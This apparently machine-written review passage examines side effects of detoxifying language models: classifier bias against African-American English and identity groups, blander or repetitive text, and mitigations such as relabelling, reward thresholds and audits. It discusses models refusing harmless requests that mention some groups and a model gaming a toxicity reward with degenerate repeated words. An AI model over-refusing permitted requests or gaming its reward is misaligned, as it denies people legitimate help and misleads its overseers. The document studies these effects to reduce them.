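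A biased toxicity score could cause refusals that seem to depend on a group's name, but so could refusal training alone. If most of the training examples that mention Jewish people are hateful requests, a model may learn to refuse any request that mentions them, just as a classifier can learn to treat "gay" as a sign of abuse. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with requests for harmful text about different groups. Every model refused most often when the group was Jews or Muslims, while Christians were among the three religious groups with the fewest refusals. Refusing such requests is usually right, but the higher refusal rates for some groups could easily carry over to harmless requests.

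A toxicity reward could also make existing refusals more common, because polite refusals contain almost nothing offensive. Suppose a harmless answer about gay people has a toxicity score of 0.25 and a refusal has 0.02. If the reward is 1 minus toxicity and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, fully optimizing this objective multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(0.23/0.1), or about 10. A chatbot that already refuses 5% of the time would then refuse 34% of the time, while a plain language model that refuses once in a million times would still almost never refuse.

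## Does the text become repetitive or bland?

Training a language model against a toxicity classifier can ruin its text if nothing keeps the model close to the original. With a KL penalty, the text stays readable and loses only a little variety. It is less clear whether the text becomes bland, meaning fluent but with little content. A toxicity reward does create an incentive for bland text, but this incentive and a few example outputs are most of the evidence that toxicity rewards in particular cause it. Detoxification studies have mainly measured grammar, relevance and repeated phrases, and bland text can score well on all of these.

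### Broken text

Faal and colleagues used PPO to train the smallest GPT-2 with and without the KL penalty, and printed five continuations from each model. The table has three of them, shortened.

| Prompt | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two Asian girls are talking about | "the film itself, the studio" | "success, the government said today. The con cour cour cour" |
| I see a Black woman with | "a large family. I know many of her members." | "a positive influence on the relationship with the relationship with the relationship" |
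| After talking with her, I am sure she is full | "of enthusiasm and constructive interest" | "time. The Government has said that the Recomm Recomm Recomm" |

A toxicity classifier probably gives "cour cour cour" a low score because it insults nobody, so a model can get a high reward by writing it. The penalty discourages such text. Suppose the original model gives "cour" a probability of one in a million, and the trained model gives it 0.9. The logarithm of the ratio is 13.7, so the penalty is 1.37 at β = 0.1. A reward of 1 minus toxicity can't rise by more than 1, so the penalty is larger than any reward the model could gain by writing the word.

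Faal and colleagues give no figures for how often the text broke down. Quark, a method that learns from samples sorted by reward, does not need the penalty. When Lu and colleagues removed it, the text stayed about as fluent and varied as before.

### Fluency

Researchers usually measure fluency by having a second language model compute the perplexity of the detoxified model's output. Very high perplexity often means that the output is ungrammatical or incoherent. In the dialect tests, by contrast, the detoxified model itself predicted text written by people.

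The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Large, with GPT-2 XL computing the perplexity. Two-word diversity is the number of different word pairs in a text divided by its length, and three-word diversity is the same measure for groups of three.

| Method | Perplexity | Two-word diversity | Three-word diversity | Perplexity, story prompts | Two-word diversity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
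| No detoxification | 11.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 13.0 | 0.82 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 38.1 | 0.86 |
| PPLM | 32.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 36.2 | 0.87 |
| GeDi | 60.0 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 91.2 | 0.86 |
| DExperts | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 42.5 | 0.86 |
| PPO | 14.3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 15.5 | 0.81 |
| Quark | 12.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 14.5 | 0.82 |

PPO and Quark seem to preserve fluency much better than the steering methods. GeDi's perplexity is more than five times GPT-2's, and DExperts' is nearly three times GPT-2's.

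The gap may be exaggerated. Lu and colleagues copied the steering methods' figures from Liu and colleagues' earlier paper. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists the same figures for GeDi and DExperts but gives unmodified GPT-2 a perplexity of 25.6 instead of 11.3. Compared with 25.6, DExperts multiplies perplexity by only 1.27 and GeDi by 2.3.

The choice of baseline matters even more for PPO and Quark. If GPT-2's text has a perplexity of 11.3, they left its fluency almost unchanged. If it is 25.6, their text is about twice as predictable as GPT-2's, as we would expect if it had become bland. The 11.3 baseline is more likely to be the right one, because Lu and colleagues ran PPO and Quark themselves and probably measured GPT-2 in the same way, but we can't confirm this from the published tables.

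Average perplexity can also hide a problem with one kind of prompt. Faal and colleagues measured perplexity on continuations of Wikipedia sentences about different groups. After PPO, it changed by less than 10% for gender and for all four ethnic groups, but rose from 71 to 95 for religion. The original model's perplexity is reported as 71.18 for prompts about both religion and women, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

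### Variety

Low perplexity is not always a good sign, because predictable text scores well. A model that ended every text with "and that is why it is so important to all of us" would score better than one that wrote an original joke.

Diversity measures detect some problems that perplexity misses. "The cat sat on the mat and the cat slept" has ten words and eight distinct pairs of adjacent words, so its two-word diversity is 0.8. "Cour" repeated ten times has only one distinct pair and scores 0.1. These measures reflect only the variety of wording, so a model could score well while writing only about office meetings, if it described them in many different ways.

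PPO and Quark lowered two-word diversity from 0.85 to 0.80 on RealToxicityPrompts. That is about one fewer distinct word pair in a 20-word continuation, which a reader would hardly notice. On story prompts, PPO lowered it by 0.01 and Quark didn't change it. Three-word diversity barely changed, but it is less able to show differences between methods, since a 20-word text contains only 18 groups of three and can't score above 0.90.

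Harder optimisation can do much more damage. When Lu and colleagues trained Quark only on its least toxic samples instead of on all five groups, the text became more repetitive (two-word diversity fell from 0.79 to 0.43) and less fluent (perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9). They suspected the model had overfitted to the small set of best samples.

*Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* also lists results for DPO, which learns from pairs of texts. DPO reached a toxicity probability of 0.026, lower than Quark's 0.035, with a two-word diversity of 0.76. FUDGE, a steering method, scored 0.78 on the same diversity measure, so steering can reduce variety too.

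Recent research treats loss of variety as a general risk of reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes how a model trained only to maximise expected reward often concentrates on a few high-reward answers and suppresses others that are just as good, which is called mode collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds that this can only be detected by comparing many outputs, because each one may be excellent on its own even when they are nearly the same.

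These arguments concern rewards in general and apply less directly to toxicity. A reward for helpfulness may favour one kind of answer to a question, whereas a huge number of different texts are harmless. In principle, a model can therefore earn a high reward from a toxicity classifier without losing much variety.

*RL-IF* (2026) compares two versions of reinforcement learning for detoxification at the same level of toxicity. The new method, RINSE, had a two-word diversity of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for the baseline, and its text also had lower perplexity. The variety of the text therefore depends partly on how the training works. The comparison has no figures for the model before training, so it doesn't show how much variety either method lost.

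### Why a toxicity reward could favour dull text

The ideal model under a KL penalty keeps texts with equal rewards in their original proportions. But a classifier rarely gives two texts exactly the same score, so some harmless texts get higher rewards than others.

Suppose "The meeting has moved to Tuesday" scores 0.02 and "My uncle snores like a broken tractor" scores 0.12. If the reward is 1 minus toxicity and β is 0.05, ideal training multiplies the odds of the first sentence relative to the second by

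e^((0.98 − 0.88) / 0.05) = e² ≈ 7.4.

The scores needn't be wrong for this to happen. Perhaps 12% of raters really would object to the joke about the uncle.

We can extend the example to 100 equally likely sentences, 50 plain ones that score 0.02 and 50 lively ones that score 0.12. Ideal training cuts the share of lively sentences from 50% to 12%, a 76% drop. Variety, measured by entropy, drops by only 28%, to that of a choice among 72 equally likely sentences, because all 50 plain ones remain common. A small drop in diversity can therefore accompany a large change in tone.

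Steering creates the same incentive. At the strength of 50 that Deng and Raffel used for reward-augmented decoding, a reward difference of 0.10 between two candidate words multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring word relative to the other by e⁵, or about 150.

The example assumes that livelier text gets higher toxicity scores. This is plausible for sarcasm, quarrels and crude jokes, but there is no obvious reason to expect it of surprising facts or unusual metaphors. A toxicity reward is more likely to make a model cautious than to make it dull in every respect.

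Faal and colleagues' examples fit this suspicion. Before training, GPT-2 continued five prompts with sex, violence and abuse. After training with the KL penalty, three of the five continuations were about a film project, a team's budget and growing a company. These examples don't show how the model usually writes, because there are so few of them and the prompts seem to have been picked to provoke toxic text.

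### What human raters noticed

Welbl and colleagues asked the raters in their toxicity study whether each text was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. The ratings hardly changed after detoxification. The largest difference was 4 percentage points, in consistency, where PPLM scored 0.96 and the original model 0.92. (The paper's text describes this as a difference in grammar, but its table of ratings lists it under consistency.) Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the rating, which helped its scores. Consistency fell to 0.89 when the strictest training filter was combined with the output filter.

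These questions weren't very sensitive. The strictest training filter made the model about as bad at predicting web text as a model less than a third its size trained without the filter. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet the raters gave the filtered model 0.97 for comprehensibility, 0.90 for consistency and 0.98 for grammar, compared with 0.98, 0.92 and 0.98 for the original. If they hardly noticed such a large loss of ability, they could easily have missed the text becoming duller, especially since nobody asked them about it. Welbl and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning.

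Lu and colleagues had people compare Quark's text with text from each of the other methods. The raters judged which text was more topical, meaning more natural, relevant and logical, and which was more fluent, meaning more grammatical and coherent. The table shows how often they preferred Quark and how often they preferred the other method on RealToxicityPrompts. In the remaining cases, neither won.

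| Quark compared with | More topical: Quark / other | More fluent: Quark / other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no detoxification | 22% / 14% | 26% / 19% |
| GeDi | 21% / 13% | 29% / 15% |
| DExperts | 18% / 18% | 26% / 21% |
| PPO | 22% / 14% | 28% / 18% |

This is good evidence that Quark didn't make the text less coherent. If training had made the text drift into generalities unrelated to the prompt, raters should have found it less topical than GPT-2's, but they found it more topical. More than half of the comparisons had no winner, though, and a relevant, grammatical text can still be dull. PPO's text did somewhat worse than Quark's, and Lu and colleagues didn't have raters compare it directly with GPT-2's.

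### Shorter text after training on rewritten abuse

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, found that output was shorter after detoxification but concluded that there was no mode collapse. Instead of using a toxicity reward, they had a language model rewrite hateful posts in milder words, used a classifier to help choose the best versions, and trained another model on 640 of the results.

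In the main test with GPT-2 XL, the average continuation shrank from 17.9 to 16.4 tokens. The share of continuations with one to ten tokens rose from 3.4% to 7.4%, and the share of empty ones rose from 1.1% to 1.7%. Shao and colleagues searched the output for stock phrases such as "as an AI" and found no refusals or standard answers.

However, two-word diversity fell by half, from 0.43 to 0.22. These values are lower than Lu and colleagues' partly because Shao and colleagues pooled 25 continuations per prompt, and a larger collection of text repeats more pairs. More moderate vocabulary, which Shao and colleagues give as the reason for the fall, is unlikely to explain all of it. The toxic words they counted dropped from 38 to 23 per thousand tokens, and each word belongs to at most two pairs, so this change affects only about 3% of pairs.

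Detoxification may not be the main cause either. In another version of the experiment, a model rewrote the posts following a simple instruction, without the extra steps that suppress toxic words and choose the best rewrite. Training on these texts reduced the toxicity probability only from 0.54 to 0.48, but two-word diversity still fell from 0.43 to 0.30. More than half of the loss of diversity appeared with hardly any detoxification. Training on a few hundred texts in a similar style may be enough to make a model less varied.

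Some of the output looks bland. Given a hostile claim about women who sleep with trans women, the detoxified GPT-2 XL added ", according to this perspective" in one example and "if necessary" in another. Both endings are polite, say almost nothing, and leave the claim unchallenged. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger detoxification may make text more conservative or "template-like" and weaken sarcasm and emotion. They relied mainly on automatic measures of quality, so they couldn't say how much readers would notice.

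### Do detoxified chat models pay less attention to the prompt?

A bland chatbot might give much the same reply whatever the user writes. *Let the Models Respond* (Scalena, Sarti and colleagues, 2023) examines a related question in two chat models, RedPajama 3B and Falcon 7B. The researchers detoxified each model in two ways, by training it on reasoned replies to hate speech and by reinforcement learning with a hate-speech classifier as the reward.

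They used gradients to estimate how much each token of the prompt influenced the reply, and scaled these influences to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy, which is high when influence is spread evenly. For a four-token prompt, equal shares of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39 nats, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

Reinforcement learning left this distribution about the same, whereas training on reasoned replies made it more even. So there was no sign that the classifier reward changed which parts of the prompt mattered. But because the shares always add up to 1, they can't show whether the prompt as a whole came to matter less. The reinforcement learning was also mild, reducing the share of toxic replies by only 20% to 23%, so a stronger reward might have had more effect.

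The printed replies vary a lot in style. After reinforcement learning, RedPajama answered an insult about a woman called Joanna with a description that could fit almost anyone, calling her "a complex character" who is passionate about her work and has a good relationship with her family. Falcon answered a racist remark by attributing it to a fan of "Stan Dickens", which is more strange than bland. The model trained on reasoned replies lectured the user about stereotypes and repeated itself.

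## Can the side effects be reduced without losing the gain?

The side effects can be partly reduced. Researchers can make a toxicity classifier less biased, mainly by correcting the labels it learns from, and simple calculations suggest that a differently shaped reward would leave far more harmless text unpenalized. Changing a model's training data can also make its toxicity easier to control. But there is little direct evidence that any of these remedies preserves a model's ability to write in African-American English (AAE) or about minorities, because the experiments mostly measure toxicity and fluency.

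### Correcting the labels

The easiest remedy is to tell raters more about what they are reading. Sap and colleagues' raters found AAE tweets less offensive when they knew the likely dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) also recommends recruiting AAE speakers or experts as raters, but doesn't test this.

The researchers tested whether debiasing methods can make up for bad labels, using 86,000 tweets, of which raters had called 32,000 toxic. One method trains two models together. A simple model gets only the suspect features, such as the number of swearwords or the probability that the tweet is in AAE, while the main model gets the whole text. Since the simple model already accounts for whatever those features predict, the main model gains less from relying on them. The researchers discard the simple model after training.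 Another method keeps only a third of the training tweets, for example the ones that are hardest to classify, because shortcuts such as "swearword means toxic" tend to work on the easy ones.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues tried changing the labels. They gave GPT-3 four example translations and had it translate AAE tweets into White-Aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged its translation non-toxic, they relabelled the tweet as non-toxic. This changed 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic.

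| Classifier | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by White authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Trained with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Trained on the hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Trained on corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race. Training on the hardest third helped with AAE but slightly increased the ratio between the flagging rates for Black and White authors, from 1.74 to 1.84. Correcting the labels lowered the ratio to 1.53 and reduced F1 by less than one point. F1 is a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of toxic tweets the classifier flags with the share of flagged tweets that are toxic.

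Debiasing for swearwords had larger drawbacks. The two-model method reduced false positives on harmless tweets with swearwords from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%, and false positives on harmless tweets that mention minorities rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Some of the drop in accuracy may not mean the classifier got worse, because the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels.

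The relabelling result is encouraging but not conclusive. The procedure only changed labels on AAE tweets from toxic to non-toxic, so flagging would probably have fallen somewhat even if it often picked the wrong tweets. Relabelling 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets as non-toxic would have been a good control. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%, which suggests that about 150 of the relabelled tweets really were toxic. They warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice, since its training data probably contained little AAE, and recommend translations by people instead.

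Zhou and colleagues tested only the classifiers and didn't train a language model with them. An improvement of this size might not help much in training. In the earlier example, the model started out equally likely to write AAE or WAE, and a gap of 0.20 between the two dialects' toxicity scores reduced AAE to 12% of its output. Correcting the labels cut false positives on AAE by about a quarter. If it also cut the gap by a quarter, to 0.15, AAE would make up 18% of the output. For AAE to stay at 40%, the gap would have to shrink to 0.04.

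### Teaching the reward model about identity groups

Faal and colleagues used a modified classifier as the reward when training a language model. Besides predicting whether a comment is toxic, the classifier predicts the kind of toxicity and which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations the comment mentions. The six tasks share one BERT network, and each has its own small output layer. The researchers trained the classifier to minimise the sum of the six errors, starting with the five extra tasks and adding toxicity after two passes through the data.

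Training a network to recognise mentions of gay people is meant to make it less likely to confuse them with abuse, but the training objective doesn't prevent the confusion. If the data is unbalanced, the word "gay" still appears mostly in toxic comments, and a network that is better at recognising the group could also be more consistent in treating mentions of it as evidence of toxicity.

The extra tasks clearly made the classifier more accurate. Faal and colleagues compared it with a version trained on toxicity alone:

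| Reward model | Share of flagged comments that are toxic | Share of toxic comments flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 83% | 71% | 0.77 |
| All six tasks | 89% | 90% | 0.89 |

For every 1,000 toxic comments, these figures imply about 144 false positives for the first model and 114 for the second, a reduction of about 21%. The results are not broken down by identity group, so the reduction may have been larger, smaller or absent for harmless comments about gay people or Muslims. The toxicity task also left out about 396,000 comments that some raters, but fewer than half, had called toxic. A classifier would need those comments to learn to give mildly objectionable text an intermediate score.

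The researchers tested how the trained GPT-2 handles identity by having it continue Wikipedia sentences from BOLD. The table gives the probability that Perspective classified at least one of 20 continuations as toxic.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-2 | Further training on non-toxic text | PPO with the new reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.022 |
| Men | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.020 |
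| European Americans | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.018 |
| African Americans | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Asian Americans | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.034 |
| Latino Americans | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.020 |
| Religion | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.020 |

Toxicity fell by more than 90% for every group, and the gap between African and European Americans disappeared. Asian Americans ended up with the highest rate, but the rates are so low that a few prompts can change the order. The figures for Latino Americans are all whole percentages, which suggests that the group had about 100 prompts, so its 2% may come from only two of them.

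This is good evidence that the model stopped insulting the groups named in its prompts. But we can't infer much about the side effects from it, because a model that changed the subject after every mention of Islam would score just as well. The one warning sign is that perplexity rose after prompts about religion. Further training on non-toxic text raised it much less, to 77 instead of 95, so not every detoxification method causes such a large rise. The religion prompts cover seven beliefs, from Christianity to atheism, and the published average doesn't show which of them caused the rise.

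Faal and colleagues also didn't train a GPT-2 with the simpler reward model, so their experiment can't show what the identity tasks contributed to the drop in toxicity, which may come entirely from PPO.

### Changing the shape of the reward

If the reward is 1 minus toxicity, the model is rewarded for changing a harmless text that scores 0.4 into one that scores 0.05. A threshold would remove that incentive. For example, the reward could be zero for any text that scores below 0.5 and 0.5 − toxicity for the rest. Under ideal training, the texts below the threshold would then keep their original proportions relative to one another, however biased the classifier's scores for them are.

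A stronger KL penalty would protect harmless text by weakening the reward's effect on all text. A coverage reward would add a bonus for harmless text about a neglected group or in its dialect. The table compares these options using the invented model from the section on classifier errors. In that model, ordinary text scores 0.05, harmless text about a minority scores 0.4, and toxic text scores 0.9.

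| Reward | Ordinary | Harmless, about a minority | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 − toxicity, β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| 1 − toxicity, β = 0.2 | 97.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Threshold at 0.5, β = 0.1 | 88.7% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 − toxicity plus a bonus of 0.35, β = 0.1 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.002% |

Doubling β preserves some of the minority text, but the threshold preserves about five times as much while leaving the same amount of toxic text. The threshold only helps with small errors. No sensible threshold would protect "I saw his ass yesterday", which Perspective scored 0.95. A threshold also doesn't discourage mild rudeness, because the reward doesn't increase when a text with a score of 0.45 is made more polite.

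The coverage bonus looks best in the table because I chose the amount that cancels the classifier's error. With a bonus of 0.5 instead of 0.35, text about the minority would make up 36% of the output. The bonus also requires a second classifier that can tell harmless text about the group from abuse, which the first one fails to do. If the bonus rewarded any mention of the group, the model could learn to insert the word "gay" into unrelated texts.

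Researchers have tried some of this. Faal and colleagues and Lu and colleagues trained models with and without the KL penalty and looked at fluency and repetition, but not at dialects or groups. Quark has something like a threshold because it treats all texts in the same fifth of its samples alike. However, the fifths are relative, so once the openly toxic text is gone, Quark sorts harmless texts by small differences in score. Saleh and colleagues combined five rewards, but none was for coverage.

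TIDE, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings, already has a fixed threshold of 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias stop there partly to avoid changing the prompt more than necessary. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE's output had a perplexity of 5.53, compared with 6.25 for reward-augmented decoding, which has no threshold and had almost the same toxicity. The threshold may not explain the difference in perplexity, because the two methods differ in many other ways, but the result shows that a method can stop at 0.5 and still compete on average toxicity.

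Developers could also add AAE prompts and harmless identity prompts to the training set, because the KL penalty restrains the model only on prompts it trains on. This could backfire if the classifier is biased, because it would also reward the model for avoiding AAE on those prompts. Adding the prompts would be safer in combination with a threshold.

### Should developers filter, rewrite or keep toxic training data?

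Developers can reduce the need for a reward by changing the training data, most simply by filtering it. Training a new model on filtered text is expensive, but developers can also continue training an existing one, as Gehman and colleagues did with GPT-2 on about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. Filtering has all the side effects of the classifier it uses, and it can also waste data. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents.

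Rewriting toxic documents would keep the information that filtering throws away. For each hateful post that their language model rewrote, Shao and colleagues picked the version with the best score on

½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity to the original.

The table shows how further training on the rewritten posts affected four models. Toxicity probability comes from 25 continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, and accuracy from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

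| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell by at least two thirds. For GPT-2 XL, it also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 on prompts about disability, a subject the rewritten posts didn't cover. But the same classifier, Detoxify, helped select the rewrites and scored the trained models, so part of the improvement may be specific to Detoxify. The models had also already been trained on unaltered web text, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer rewrote a whole pretraining collection.

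Rewriting could be worse for dialects than filtering. Shao and colleagues mention that their process removes "non-standard spellings", which many AAE texts contain. The selection formula also favours rewrites that remove the dialect. Suppose one rewrite keeps the dialect and has a toxicity score of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.95, while another in standard English scores 0.02 and 0.85. The formula gives the first 0.775 and the second 0.915, so it selects the second. A model would then be trained on text that describes the same events and opinions but no longer contains the dialect.

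A third approach keeps the toxic text so that the model learns to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the idea that a model stores concepts as directions in its hidden states. Because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. They measure the overlap of concept i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a small artificial model, a rare pattern had a high overlap, which fell as the pattern became more common in the training data. So a model that has hardly seen any toxic text might store toxicity in nearly the same place as something harmless, and steering it away from one would disturb the other.

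Li and colleagues tested this with a language model of about 1 billion parameters. They trained versions on the same amount of text from C4, the filtered web collection, plus increasing amounts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They steered each model while it wrote by shifting 30 of its attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens, away from toxicity. The table gives average toxicity, scored by Perspective from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

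| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

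Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic at about the same loss. The advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model was much better on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 compared with 13.3). Adding more than 10% toxic text made the steered models worse again.

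The extra toxic text also helped when the researchers trained the models on pairs of answers (DPO) instead of steering them. After DPO, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the model with 10% toxic text, and their losses were almost equal, at 2.71 and 2.73. The 10% model's result is a better balance of toxicity and loss than any steering setting in the table achieved on that benchmark.

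Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tested labeling each training text with either its toxicity score or a sentence that describes it as toxic or non-toxic. The user later asks the model for non-toxic text. Toxicity fell by about half on ToxiGen but by less than 10% on RealToxicityPrompts. The labels came from Perspective, so harmless AAE would often be labeled toxic.

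Keeping toxic data seems the most promising of these approaches, because its purpose is to separate toxicity from everything else. But it may not separate toxicity from identity. People on a board like this one presumably mention minorities mostly to abuse them, so training on their posts could make the model associate identity with toxicity more strongly. Loss on general web text wouldn't reveal that. The approach is also risky for downloadable models, since anyone can switch off the steering and use the more toxic model underneath.

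### Do recent methods test for side effects?

Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues published their warnings in 2021, but papers on newer detoxification methods often omit the tests those two teams used. Four of the methods from 2025 and 2026 were tested on prompts about identity groups, but only to measure how toxic the answers are. Li and colleagues and Shao and colleagues use ToxiGen this way, and Saglam and Kalogerias use all 23,679 prompts in BOLD. None of the main papers reports how well the detoxified model predicts or writes AAE, or how often it mentions an identity group.

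The fourth, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), steers a model through the attention heads that seem to cause its toxicity. It warns that detoxification could censor "marginalized voices", but it measures only toxicity and text quality. When two people rated 60 outputs blind, average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184 and fluency fell from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2. On one dataset, doubling the steering strength with 72 heads lowered the toxicity score from 0.32 to 0.01, but perplexity doubled and an automatic fluency rating dropped from 1.28 to 0.45. If general fluency can fall this far, the model's handling of dialects could get worse at much milder settings.

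*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. Its other datasets contain general instructions and factual questions. This reflects a change in what "detoxification" means for chatbots, and tests of dialect or coverage don't obviously fit the new meaning.

### An audit for detoxified models

A useful audit compares the same model before and after detoxification. It should also include a control model trained the same way, but with the toxicity scores shuffled at random among the texts. If the control also gets worse at African American English, the training procedure is causing the damage, not the toxicity reward. Stronger detoxification usually does more damage, so the auditor should test several strengths and compare methods at the same level of toxicity.

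The tests would be:

1. **Toxicity.** A downloadable classifier that had no part in the training scores the outputs, with its version recorded. People rate a random sample, including texts with low scores, to find abuse that the classifier misses.
2. **Dialect.** The model predicts and continues tweets in AAE and their WAE translations. Raters who speak AAE judge whether the continuations are fluent, relevant and still in the dialect.
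3. **Identity.** The model responds to harmless prompts that differ only in the group they name, including majority groups. Raters judge relevance and accuracy, and the auditor counts refusals.
4. **Topic frequency.** The model writes at least 10,000 texts from open-ended prompts, and people count the harmless ones about each group.
5. **Variety.** The auditor measures word-pair diversity within and across texts, and asks raters which of two texts has more to say.

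For the prediction part of the dialect test, the auditor should use the probability of the whole continuation, because an average per token can hide a large loss. The relevant quantity is

D = [log P(AAE) − log P(WAE)] after detoxification − [log P(AAE) − log P(WAE)] before.

If the AAE and WAE continuations have log probabilities of −60 and −57 before and −66 and −58 after, D is −8 − (−3) = −5. The AAE version has become about 150 times less likely relative to the WAE version, although for a 20-token text this is only 0.25 nats per token. Output filters don't change the model's probabilities, so for them the auditor would compare how often the filter accepts each version.

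The human evaluation needs more prompts than the 50 per dialect that Xu and colleagues used. Suppose raters prefer the detoxified model's text in 50% of comparisons after WAE prompts but only 40% after AAE prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who treats the two sets as independent needs about 390 prompts per dialect. The collection that Xu and colleagues used has 2,019 pairs, which is enough for this test.
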